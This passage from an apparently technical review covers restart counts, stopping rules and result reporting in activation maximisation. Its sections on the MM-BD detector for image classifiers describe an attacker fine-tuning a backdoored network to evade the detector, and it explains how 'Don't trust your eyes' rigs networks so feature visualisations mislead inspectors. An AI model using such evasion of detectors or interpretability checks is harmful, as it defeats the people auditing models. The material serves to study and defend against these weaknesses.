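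*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compares five restarts of 100 steps with one run of 500 steps for adversarial attacks on 64 defended classifiers. The attack combines each new gradient with the previous search direction, which makes it move around more than ordinary gradient ascent does. The five restarts and the long run fooled the classifiers almost equally often. Their success rates differed by less than 0.3 percentage points on 63 classifiers and by 0.45 points on the other. The five restarts did better on 39 classifiers, the long run did better on 23, and they tied on two.

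The search method made more difference. One 100-step run of the new attack did at least as well as five restarts of APGD, an established attack, on about three quarters of the classifiers. APGD made most of its progress early in each run, while the new attack was often still improving at the end. An optimiser that keeps exploring can evidently replace some restarts. These attacks stay close to a real image and need only change the classifier's answer, so comparing final activations might give a different result.

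Runs don't have to be the same length. György and Kocsis summarise a result by Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman for searches whose running time is random. If we know the distribution of running times, the best schedule set in advance restarts after a fixed number of steps that depends on the distribution. If we don't know it, a particular schedule with runs of different lengths takes longer by only a logarithmic factor.

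György and Kocsis run many searches in parallel and give more steps to those that, based on their progress so far, could still reach the highest value. They prove that this requires at most a quadratic increase in function evaluations over a search that starts in the right basin. In their experiments, the increase was only logarithmic.

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018), in *Effort Allocation and Statistical Inference for 1-Dimensional Multistart Stochastic Gradient Descent*, predict where each run will end and give the next steps to the run most likely to beat the current best by a set margin. On three test functions, with 9 or 20 starts, this found good solutions faster than dividing the steps equally. But the inputs had only one dimension and the gradients were noisy, so the experiments are weak evidence about images with 150,528 values.

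Dropping runs early because of low activation is also risky, since a run that starts lower can end higher. In the fourth-power example, suppose there are two patterns with λ = 2 and λ = 1. A start that contains 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second has an activation of 0.66 and ends at 1, while a start that contains 0.55 of the first and 0.2 of the second has an activation of only 0.18 but ends at 2.

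It is safer to stop runs that are heading for an optimum already found. Žilinskas and colleagues compare each new run with the stored paths of earlier ones. After a few steps, their program takes small trial steps of equal size from a point on the new path and a point on a stored one. If both points lie in the same bowl-shaped basin, the trial steps bring them closer together. The program stops the new run if this happens consistently. On test functions with 100 variables and ten minima, it needed about 434 function evaluations to find all the minima, compared with 1,581 for ordinary restarts. Those functions suited the method perfectly because each basin was exactly quadratic. The method would save little on a unit with so many peaks that runs rarely reach the same one twice.

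### The counts people use

The next table shows what several restart counts from this literature can achieve. The third column gives the smallest p for which that many restarts succeed with 95 per cent confidence. The last column applies to the fourth-power example with 100 rivals, where p is 0.061.

| Restarts | Used by | Smallest p for 95% confidence | Chance of finding the best pattern among 101 |
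|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bladon and Bent; Yamamura and colleagues | 0.45 | 27% |
| 9 | Erhan and colleagues | 0.28 | 43% |
| 10 | Xiao and Kreiman | 0.26 | 47% |
| 20 | Tashiro and colleagues | 0.14 | 71% |
| 30 | (for comparison) | 0.10 | 85% |
| 50 | Liu and colleagues | 0.06 | 96% |
| 10,000 | Mosbach and colleagues | 0.0003 | over 99.9% |

Five restarts are enough to notice that a unit has several common optima, but they easily miss one that attracts a tenth of the starts. Thirty restarts reliably find an optimum of that size, but they miss one that attracts a hundredth of the starts about three times out of four. Going from nine restarts to ten makes almost no difference.

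Researchers often choose these counts for reasons that have little to do with p. Bladon and Bent stopped at five because of their budget, and Yamamura and colleagues used the same number as the earlier study of APGD so that their comparison would match it. De Amorim criticises the same habit in clustering research, including his own earlier work. Studies there use 10, 20, 50 or 100 restarts, usually without a justification. In one benchmark he discusses, 100 repeats reduced the share of wrong clusters from about 15 to 6 per cent, but the researchers could not have derived the number 100 from p because they didn't know p.

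De Amorim also warns that a fixed count can distort comparisons between methods. If a difficult data set gets too few restarts, the standard method produces a poor result, which makes any new method look better. Similarly, in activation maximisation, one unit could seem to respond less strongly than another only because its best optimum has a smaller basin and the restarts missed it.

### A procedure for choosing the number

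The following procedure uses a fixed rule for stopping but lets the number of restarts vary between units.

1. Before the first run, choose the step limit, the value to compare (the activation or the full objective), and the smallest improvement worth having, such as 1 per cent.
2. Run ten pilot restarts on a random sample of units. Continue a few of the runs well past the step limit, and if their values still rise noticeably, raise the limit and repeat the pilot.
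3. For each pilot unit, plot the best value against the number of restarts.
4. Keep restarting until 29 runs in a row have failed to improve the best value by at least 1 per cent, or until the total reaches a maximum that the budget allows.
5. Report the number of runs, all their final values, and whether the search ended by the rule or by reaching the maximum.

The plot in step 3 should not depend on the order in which the runs happened to finish. If we sort the n final values from lowest to highest as x₁, …, xₙ, the average best value over all possible choices of m runs is

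Σ xᵢ C(i − 1, m − 1) / C(n, m)

where the sum runs from i = m to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten runs reached an activation of 2 and the other eight reached 1, the curve rises from 1.2 for one run to 1.78 for five and 2 for ten. The last step of the curve equals the gap between the two best values divided by n, which is the rough estimate of the expected gain from the previous section on cost. A curve that still climbs steeply at its right-hand end is a clear reason to continue. A flat one is weaker evidence, because ten runs can't reveal a peak that none of them reached.

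The number 29 in step 4 comes from the restart formula. If each run had at least a 10 per cent chance of a worthwhile improvement, 29 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. For a 5 per cent chance of improvement, the same standard requires 59 failures. De Amorim describes a similar calculation by Corominas, which fixes the total number of restarts in advance. In step 4, the count resets after each improvement, so the search could stop too early at several points. The 5 per cent limit therefore applies to each new best value, and the risk for the whole search can be higher.

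In the fourth-power example with 100 rivals, waiting for 29 failures would end the search at the wrong pattern about 15 per cent of the time, and waiting for 59 would do so about 2 per cent of the time. For thousands of units, waiting for even 29 failures may take too much computation. A researcher could instead apply the full rule to the pilot sample, choose a common number of restarts that was enough for most of those units, and use the remaining computation on units whose best run reached a much higher activation than all their other runs.

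## How the results of several restarts are combined

When Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, they considered three options for when different starts lead to different optima: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or display all of them. In their experiments they kept the best image for each unit, and for four third-layer units they also printed the images from the other starts.

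### Keeping the highest activation

If an image of the allowed norm produces an activation of 8.4, the unit's maximum is at least 8.4. Every run therefore gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Best-of-n keeps the highest of these bounds, but no number of restarts gives an upper bound. Each lower bound holds even if the search went badly, and anyone who has the image can check it with one forward pass. The activation must be measured on the final image itself, without the penalties or random shifts used during the search.

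The highest of n values also tends to rise with n. In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) criticise a similar habit in machine learning, where researchers train a network several times and publish the score of the best copy. The researchers usually don't say how many copies they trained, so readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or from more attempts. Of more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension test, none used statistical tests or confidence intervals, and most gave only the best score.

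Under best-of-n, a unit can seem more responsive than another just because it was given more restarts. If two units have the same normal distribution of final activations, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the mean, the best of thirty restarts on one will be about 8 per cent higher on average than the best of five on the other. Longer runs can have the same effect. Units compared by best-of-n therefore need the same number of restarts and the same step limit.

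If the numbers of restarts already differ, the results can be corrected afterwards. Bajgar and colleagues propose reporting the expected best of n runs, estimated from a larger number of runs. This can be calculated with the formula for the average best value in the procedure for choosing the number of restarts. Their version of the formula can count the same run more than once, which makes the estimate slightly too low on average. With two runs at 2 and eight at 1, it gives an expected best of five of 1.67 instead of 1.78.

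Even with equal numbers of restarts, a unit can rank too low if its best optimum has a small basin. Suppose two units have the same true maximum, and a single run reaches it 50 per cent of the time for the first unit and 5 per cent of the time for the second. Ten restarts will find it 99.9 per cent of the time for the first unit and 40 per cent of the time for the second.

The highest activation found among natural images also depends on how many images are tested. Xiao and Kreiman drew random samples from ImageNet and recorded the highest activation in each sample, for 100 units in each of four layers. This maximum grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample size. An optimised image that activates a unit more strongly than all 1.4 million images in the data set is therefore much stronger evidence of an extreme response than one that does so for a thousand images.

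### A backdoor test that uses only the maximum

In the backdoor detector *MM-BD*, best-of-n is exactly what the method needs, because only the size of the margin counts. For a classifier with K classes, it works as follows:

1. For each class, draw 30 random images with every pixel value uniform between 0 and 1.
2. From each image, run gradient ascent on the margin, moving any value that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest limit. Stop when the margin changes by less than 0.001 per cent from one step to the next.
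3. Keep the largest of the 30 margins as the score of that class.
4. Set aside the highest class score, r, and fit a Gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers) to the other K − 1 scores.
5. Compute p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1), where H(r) is the probability under the fitted distribution that one class scores r or less. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the highest score as its target.

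The exponent accounts for r having been chosen as the highest score. With ten classes, a score that a single ordinary class would exceed only 1 per cent of the time gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, which is too high to count as evidence of a backdoor. For the test to report a backdoor, r must lie in the top 0.57 per cent of the fitted distribution with ten classes, and in the top 0.05 per cent with 100.

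The developers trained 30 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and 30 networks for each of ten kinds of backdoor. The detector found the backdoor and identified the right class in 77 to 100 per cent of the backdoored networks, depending on the kind of backdoor. It found no backdoor in 87 per cent of the clean networks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found nine of ten backdoors and reported none in the ten clean networks.

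The false alarm rate of 13 per cent on CIFAR-10 is well above the intended 5 per cent. The developers point out that only nine scores are left for fitting the Gamma distribution. Another likely cause is that the procedure always leaves out the highest score. If there is no backdoor, that score belongs with the others, and leaving it out makes the fitted distribution too narrow. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91 to 82 per cent.

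The developers say that using exactly 30 starts is not critical to accuracy. This is plausible if the target class has such a large margin that even a mediocre run stands out, or if its basin is large. But if only a tenth of starts can find a backdoor, the number does matter, because five starts would often miss it.

More restarts don't help if an attacker has removed the high maximum. The developers tested an attacker who controls the whole training process and fine-tunes the network to shrink the target's largest margin and raise those of the other classes. The trigger still worked on 96 per cent of images, but p was 0.34, so the detector found nothing. The attack was slow, taking 642 minutes for one pass through the training data, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training.

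The detector can also miss a weak backdoor because some ordinary classes have large margins. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) address this by using ten clean images of each class to learn which features in the network's last convolutional layer the network needs to recognise that class. The search then maximises the margin minus a penalty, which grows as the features of the optimised image become more similar to those of the class. The penalty removes most of an ordinary class's margin, which comes only from the class's own features, but the target class can still get a margin from the trigger.

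They tested both versions with the smallest amount of poisoned data that made each attack work. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for some of their CIFAR-10 tests. In the attacks with mixed labels, the attacker also puts the trigger on images of other classes and leaves their labels correct, so that the trigger works only on the intended source class.

| Networks | Original detector | With the penalty |
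|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 | 96 |
| Small patch, one source class | 66 | 96 |
| Single pixel, one source class | 68 | 100 |
| Single pixel, one source class, mixed labels | 20 | 94 |
| Faint chessboard, one source class, mixed labels | 0 | 66 |
| Warped image, one source class | 0 | 20 |
| Warped image, all source classes | 90 | 88 |

The penalty helps a great deal in most rows, though it requires clean images, which the original detector doesn't.

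Each of these percentages summarises ten networks, each tested with five seeds. If the seed never changed the verdict on a network, every percentage would be a multiple of ten. The original detector's results of 86, 66 and 68 per cent are not, so in each of those groups at least one network received different verdicts from different seeds. Yang and colleagues used the original detector's default settings, so even its usual number of starts doesn't always give a consistent verdict on a borderline case. Repeating the whole test with new seeds shows which verdicts are borderline.

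### Averaging the images or the activations

Averaging the optimised images can produce an image to which the unit doesn't respond at all. As Karantzas and colleagues explain, complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation regardless of their phase, meaning where the light and dark bars fall. A simple model of such a cell is

h(x) = (a·x)² + (b·x)²

where a and b are striped patterns of norm 1, a quarter of a cycle apart. Any grating with the same orientation and spacing has an activation of ρ² if its norm is ρ, so restarts will end at gratings with random phases.

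Suppose two runs end half a cycle apart. Relative to mid-grey, one image has brightness values of 1, 0, −1, 0 across each cycle, and the other has −1, 0, 1, 0. Their average is 0 everywhere, which is a uniform grey image. It gives the model cell an activation of zero, the lowest possible, although both runs found a global optimum.

With n random phases, the gratings rarely cancel exactly, but the activation of their average is only ρ²/n in expectation. Rescaling the average to norm ρ restores the full activation in this model, because a sum of such gratings is another grating. However, the rescaled average has a single phase, so it doesn't show that the cell responds to every phase. For separate patterns, rescaling doesn't restore the full activation. In the fourth-power example with all λs equal to 1, each pattern has an activation of 1, but the rescaled average of two patterns has an activation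 of only 0.5.

Averaging works when all runs climb the same peak and differ only in leftover noise. In the earlier example with a first-layer unit, 150,528 inputs and no rescaling, each final image was half pattern and half noise by energy, so its cosine similarity to the unit's weights was about 0.71. The average of ten such images has a similarity of 0.95, because the noise partly cancels while the pattern stays. To check whether averaging is safe, one can rescale the average to the norm of the individual images and run it through the network. If its activation is clearly lower than theirs, the runs did not all find the same pattern.

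Unlike the maximum, the mean of the final activations doesn't systematically rise with the number of restarts, and its standard error shrinks as 1/√n. But the mean measures how well a typical run does, which depends on the optimiser and the step limit as well as on the unit. The maximum is therefore the better estimate of how strongly the unit can respond.

A mean should come with the spread, and preferably with the individual values. In the fourth-power example with ten rivals, the mean is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.41, but every run ends at either 1 or 2. A reader given only the mean and standard deviation could not tell that the runs fall into two groups.

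### Showing every run

Displaying the images from every restart avoids blurring them into an average or having to choose just one. Karantzas and colleagues do this for five neurons from area V4 of the macaque visual cortex. For each neuron, they show optimised images from different noise seeds side by side, above the natural images with the strongest and weakest predicted responses.

With thousands of units, there are too many images to inspect one by one, so one can group similar images and show one per group, along with the number of runs that ended there. The image shown should be one that a run produced, since the average of a group can again be blurred. Karantzas and colleagues used DreamSim, a similarity measure based on human judgements, to compare natural images, and it could also group restarts. The counts reflect the sizes of the basins under the chosen starting distribution. A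 pattern reached by nine runs out of ten is easier to reach than one reached by a single run, but it isn't necessarily nine times as important to what the unit does on natural images.

Bladon and Bent show how much a full display can add. They asked whether TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain-scan responses, had learned what different parts of the visual cortex respond to. They chose seven regions for which this is already well known. V1 to V4 respond to increasingly complex patterns, from small edges to curves and fragments of shapes. MT responds to motion, the fusiform face area (FFA) to faces, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to scenes and buildings.

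Bladon and Bent ran five restarts of 3,000 steps, with the same seeds and settings for every region. Each greyscale image was described by a 64 by 64 grid of Fourier coefficients and enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. They published all 35 results in a grid with one column per region, printed the final activation under each image, and marked the highest in each column with a star.

The kind of pattern depended on the region and stayed the same across seeds. Structures became larger from V1 to V4, though some V1 and V2 images were hard to tell apart. All five MT images contained sharp streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search optimised a still image. The FFA images contained eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements. The PPA images were the most consistent, but they showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes.

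The images in each row share a seed, so a shape that came from the starting noise would probably appear in several columns. The differences between columns are therefore good evidence that the patterns depend on the target region.

The star did not reliably mark the image that was easiest to interpret. In the FFA column, the restart with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. Bladon and Bent conclude that activation is a weak proxy for how recognisable an image is, and recommend inspecting several restarts to choose representative images.

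Their colour experiment suggests a reason. The best greyscale image for the FFA reached an activation of 0.339. A colour version reached 0.343, but it was overlaid with fine texture that looked nothing like a face. When restarts differ this little in activation, the highest-scoring run may simply be the one that produced slightly more of this texture.

Bladon and Bent also tried to suppress the texture during the search by starting at a resolution of 64 by 64 and moving to 128 and then 256. For the FFA, this raised the selectivity ratio (the target region's activation divided by the mean activation of the other regions) to 13.33, from 3.59 when the whole search ran at full resolution. In greyscale, however, the three stages were not clearly better than staying at 64 by 64, so the main experiment used the simpler version.

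The selectivity ratio is also fragile and less informative than the individual activations, because positive and negative activations in the other regions can cancel. For the greyscale FFA image in the main experiment, the other six activations range from −0.147 to 0.189 but average only 0.006, which gives a ratio of about 55. If the target activation is 0.34, the ratio rises from 3.59 to 13.33 when the mean of the other regions falls by only about 0.07.

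### Choosing by eye without finding what one expects

Choosing by eye can find a clear image that choosing by activation would miss, but the person choosing usually knows what should appear. For example, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five FFA images in the grid with the clearest face their pipeline had ever produced. They disclose this in the caption and note that the new image did not have the highest activation in its column. But the grid omits the original image, and the number of runs from which they picked the new one is unknown, so the column no longer shows what five restarts typically produce.

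Choosing the most face-like image is also best-of-n selection, but by resemblance to a face instead of activation, so it becomes more misleading as n grows. Suppose a unit has nothing to do with faces, but 5 per cent of its optimised images happen to look like one. The chance that at least one image looks like a face is 23 per cent with five restarts and 79 per cent with thirty.

Trying several settings also increases the number of candidates. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used five seeds for each feature of a diffusion model, ran each comparison with and without added noise, and reported whichever setting looked better. Two settings and five seeds give ten images to choose from at each denoising step. They evaluated the images next to dataset examples that activated the same feature, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

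A rule fixed before anyone sees the images removes most of this freedom. The rule could be to show the highest activation, the first seed, or the run closest to the median. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) used a median rule to choose one of ten trained copies of a decoder, each with a different seed, for analysis. The researchers took the copy whose validation accuracy was closest to the median. Four copies tied, so they chose among them by closeness to the median test accuracy, because the copy with the highest accuracy might have been unusually lucky. For restarts, the median run fairly illustrates a typical result, but it will miss a rare optimum and gives no information about the unit's maximum.

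Another safeguard is to check the chosen image with a measure other than the one used to choose it. Erhan and colleagues also tested each unit's optimised pattern on the other units, and found that most patterns activated mainly the unit they were made for. Bladon and Bent did the same across brain regions, and found that their V3 image had a higher predicted activation in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

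For neurons, the second measure could be the response predicted by a separately trained model. Bajgar and colleagues derive how much of the best run's advantage should carry over to the second measure. If the two measures are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the run that scores best on one is expected to exceed the mean on the other by ρ times the usual best-of-n advantage, in standard deviations. With ten runs the usual advantage is about 1.54 standard deviations, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 0.77. In some of their experiments the correlation was close to zero, and picking the best run gained almost nothing.

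Researchers can test whether images are recognisable by showing them to people who don't know the target. In the brain study, for example, they could show volunteers the seven columns without labels and ask which one was optimised for a face region. A random guess would be right one time in seven. Bladon and Bent list showing their images to human observers as future work.

Publishing the full grid lets readers make their own choice, as long as the grid includes every run. A clearer image from another experiment can go beside the grid with its own label.

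### What to report

The number of restarts is not enough for a reader to interpret a best value or a chosen image. A useful report also states:

- the starting distribution, the step limit, and whether these were the same for all units;
- every final activation, or at least the mean, standard deviation and maximum, with the penalised objective listed separately;
- how the displayed image was chosen, and whether the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the results;
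- how many images were available to choose from, including those from other settings and from earlier trials;
- how similar images were grouped, if they were, and how many runs ended in each group;
- where to find the remaining images and their seeds.

Most of this fits in a caption, for example: "We ran ten restarts from a standard Gaussian, each for 1,000 steps. The final activation was 7.9 ± 0.4 (mean and standard deviation), with a maximum of 8.6. We show the image from the run closest to the median, a rule we chose in advance. All ten images are in the supplement."

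## What random restarts miss, and what is used to find it

The experiments on mouse neurons showed that restarts can agree on one image even when many others would activate the unit almost as strongly. More restarts don't help, because gradient ascent moves on from any image that isn't a local optimum. Restarts differ only in their random numbers, so a problem with the objective or the network affects all of them.

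### A cell that responds to every phase

With the idealised complex cell, (a·x)² + (b·x)², restarts end at gratings with random phases, so several gratings together show that phase doesn't matter. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues used a less perfect model that pools several simple cells, each preferring a different phase. The preferences vary a little, so the response varies slightly with phase but always stays above 80 per cent of the maximum.

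This small ripple is enough to make the restarts misleading, because a grating at 85 per cent of the maximum activation drifts towards the preferred phase. Four of six random starts ended at the same image, the one with the highest activation. A simple cell, which does need one particular phase, would also produce a single grating, so the images don't show which kind of cell it is.

The stopping rules for restarts don't catch this either. If 30 starts ended at only two different images, Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula would put the coverage at 99 per cent. That estimate could be correct, because it concerns the basins of the optima, and most phases of the grating are not optima.

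Cadena and colleagues instead optimise a batch of n images together, starting from white noise, and maximise

Σ h(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j)

The first term is the total activation. In the second, P(x_i) is the probability that a separate network, trained on small photographs, assigns to image x_i. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured as the Euclidean distance between their activations in the layer just before the unit. All images have the same fixed norm.

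A larger λ pushes the images further apart but lowers their activation. The researchers tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one that left the average activation above 80 per cent of the maximum for the model cell, or 90 per cent for trained networks. With a suitable λ, the six images spread evenly over all phases of the grating.

They use the minimum distance because the average can be high even if many of the images are identical. With six gratings, for example, three could share one phase and the other three the opposite phase. The average difference in phase between two images is then 108 degrees, exactly the same as when all six are evenly spaced. The minimum is zero in the first case and 60 degrees in the second, so only the minimum rewards the even spread. (Cadena and colleagues say that the average would actually favour the two groups. That depends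 on the distance. With squared pixel distance the arrangements also tie, and with ordinary pixel distance the even spread wins.)

They then applied the method to all 256 units in conv3_1, a fairly early layer of the image classifier VGG-19. The diversity term made the minimum distance 2 to 100 times as large as with λ = 0, which amounts to ordinary random restarts, while the average activation stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum. The effect was much weaker in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the tolerance comes from training.

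The hundredfold figure needs care because, if two ordinary restarts happen to end at almost the same image, the minimum distance at λ = 0 is close to zero and even a modest increase produces a very large ratio. The threshold also applies to the average, so five images at 98 per cent and one at 50 per cent would pass. But a twofold increase in even the least tolerant units is good evidence that restarts understate what these units respond to.

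Some of the units responded to a texture wherever it fell. One of these responded most strongly to a dark grid on a lighter background, in any position or orientation. Other units responded only when a shape was in a particular place, but its size and colour could vary. One of these responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its field of view.

Whether the images can safely be averaged depends on the type of unit. The researchers averaged each of the 15 possible pairs of a unit's six images and rescaled the results to the original norm. The averages still activated the shape units strongly, but averaging destroyed the pattern in the texture units' images, and activation fell substantially.

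ResNet-50, another classifier trained on the same photographs, had almost no texture units of this kind in its early layers. Ordinary activation maximisation would probably have missed this difference.

### Changing the start, the objective or the landscape

Several other methods are designed to find what random restarts miss. Some choose better starting points, some change the objective, and some change the optimisation landscape.

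| Method | What it changes | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-distance term | objective | a batch optimised together, for several values of λ | someone has to choose the acceptable loss of activation |
| Style-based diversity term | objective | a batch optimised together | can add unrelated content |
| Starts from averaged photographs | start | a data set and a clustering step | different starts can still end at the same image |
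| Search in a generator's latent space | landscape | a trained generator | the generator influences the result |
| Coarse-to-fine search | landscape, in stages | a schedule of stages | can settle on the wrong peak early |
| Basin-hopping | start of each new run | many runs, one after another | looks for the best peak, not for variety |

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* comes from artistic style transfer. For every pair of filters in a layer, the program multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products. The sums form a table, called a Gram matrix, that records which patterns occur together but not where. The search maximises activation minus the similarity between the tables of different images.

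With this term, a unit that had seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads also produced images without eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that it responded mostly to fur texture. Images from the data set broadly supported this, although they included a spoon with a furry colour and texture. For another unit, the generated images showed cats, foxes and cars.

However, the diversity term sometimes added unrelated features such as eyes. It would also be a poor way to discover that a complex cell responds to every phase, because the Gram matrix barely changes when a grating shifts. The distance that Cadena and colleagues use depends on position, so it doesn't have this problem.

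Photographs can supply more varied starts than noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, do this for a class as follows:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Reduce these to two coordinates per image and sort the images into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
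4. Start one run of activation maximisation from each average.

For the "movie theater" class, this produced images of both rows of seats inside and a lit façade outside. These are two facets of the unit, meaning visibly different kinds of input that it responds to. The facets of a unit looked much the same in the first two layers and became more varied in higher layers.

The method changes only the starting image, so it can't keep a run in a facet that has no activation peak of its own. A run that started from an average of photographs of stuffed peppers produced an image without the stuffing. For some hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues started from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck, and both runs produced something like a yellow dog. The method also can't start from a facet that is missing from the data. The user sets the number of clusters, so getting ten images doesn't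 show that a unit has ten facets.

To search a generator's latent space, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, maximise

h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G is the generator and y is the latent code. Backpropagation passes through the network and then through the generator, and only y changes. They also limit each entry of y to the range that is usual for real photographs. The images look far more natural than those from a search in pixels, but they aren't necessarily more varied.

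In a follow-up paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Clune and colleagues report that different random starts often led to the same kind of image. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run produced a close-up of a flower on a green background. To get more variety, they turned the search into a sampler. Each step moves the code towards a higher class probability and towards codes typical of real images, then adds a little random noise. Ordinary activation maximisation does only the first of these. Their initial version still lacked variety, which they attributed to a poor model of typical codes. A better model produced clearly more varied images.

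Coarse-to-fine search begins with an easier version of the problem and gradually returns to the original. Walker and Sinz blurred the image less and less during the run, and Bladon and Bent raised the resolution in stages. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, which works well if the best coarse solution lies in the basin of the best fine one.

That condition can fail. For example, a function of one variable may have a hill of height 1 and width 1 and, far away, a narrow hill of height 2 and width 0.1, both shaped like a normal curve. Smoothing the function with a normal curve of width 1 lowers the broad hill to 0.71 and the narrow one to 0.20. A search that begins by finding the highest smoothed peak therefore stays on the broad hill as the smoothing is removed, although the narrow hill is twice as high. The same happens on every restart that reaches that smoothed peak.

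Basin-hopping starts each new local search from a random point near the current optimum. It always moves to the new optimum if it is better, and sometimes moves to a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Wales and Doye, in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, used this to find the lowest-energy arrangements of up to 110 atoms. They describe it as searching a surface shaped like a staircase, where the height of each point is the value of the optimum that a local search from there would reach. Unlike smoothing, this doesn't move the best optimum.

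It worked very well for most sizes and found three arrangements that nobody had reported before. But with 75 atoms, only 4 of 100 runs reached the best arrangement, even though each run made 5,000 hops. Those 4 runs had begun in the right region, while all the others settled into a different family of arrangements and never left it.

If each run has a 4 per cent chance of success, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes 74 independent runs, or 370,000 local searches. Basin-hopping therefore reduces the need for restarts but doesn't remove it. In activation maximisation, it may help when good peaks lie close together. It wouldn't reveal the complex cell's tolerance for phase, because every hop ends with a climb back to a peak.

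### High-frequency patterns are not bad luck

The high-frequency noise that penalties suppress tends to appear whatever the starting point. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions, such as pooling layers and convolutions with a stride. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all positions, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel, whatever the image. This pattern comes from the network's structure, so a new starting point doesn't remove it.

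Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, optimised ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each spatial frequency over all of them. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. An unlucky start can't explain this excess, because it appears in an average over 10,000 images. They had used scaled Fourier coordinates, which usually reduce high-frequency patterns but no longer seemed to be enough for such a deep network. They didn't see the same excess in older networks such as VGG.

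MACO represents the image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images. The search can change only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. This halves the number of values to optimise and makes a penalty on high frequencies unnecessary.

MACO also rules out some correct answers. A unit that responds best to a single grating needs an image with nearly all its energy at one frequency, which MACO can't produce. Its restarts would converge on the wrong mixture of frequencies as consistently as ordinary restarts converge on noise.

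The problem also occurs with newer methods and outside classifiers. In 2025, *Probing the Probes* found similar patterns when optimising images for directions that represent concepts. Bladon and Bent warn that their optimised images go beyond anything in natural images, and so may reflect weaknesses of the brain model rather than what a brain region encodes.

### Images that say little about normal behaviour

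An optimised image can be completely unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. For *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which this happens. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut.

The trick needs a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from activation maximisation. With a large constant k, the deceptive unit A can then work like this:

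B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search starts from noise and its image never looks like a photograph, so the gradient leads to a doughnut every time, even with a thousand random starts.

The classifier was right for 99.49 per cent of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to change the optimised images of every class in Inception-V1, an image-classification network. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. By adding a unit with a fixed pattern, they could also make the optimised images show the Mona Lisa.

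Another version needs no classifier and instead adds units that stay inactive unless the activation exceeds every value seen on natural images. Optimised images usually do exceed it, so the added units activate and control the search. Optimising for each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, which the researchers say may rarely be plausible, so they also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. For each class, they recorded which units in earlier layers responded to photographs and which to the optimised image. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

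The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. An optimised image of a cat activated much the same units as a photograph of a cat only in the last third. We would expect some difference in the earliest layers, since an optimised image needn't have natural colours or textures. The difference is harder to explain in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covers only one way of optimising images for the output classes of one network, but it is easy to repeat on others.

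Geirhos and colleagues ask how well we can predict a unit's activation for another image if we know exactly which inputs give its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. Guessing the midpoint between the values is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any rule guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

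The result holds even for some very simple functions. Let f(x₁, x₂) = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where x₁, x₂ and w all lie between 0 and 1. The highest value is always 1, at (1, 1), and the lowest is 0, at (0, 0). But f(1, 0) equals w, which could be anything between 0 and 1.

This example depends on the allowed inputs forming a square. If they all have the same norm instead, as in the exact solution for first-layer units, the best input and the highest and lowest values completely determine a weighted sum. For deeper units, local optima from many restarts give more known points, but they don't determine an unrestricted function's values between those points.

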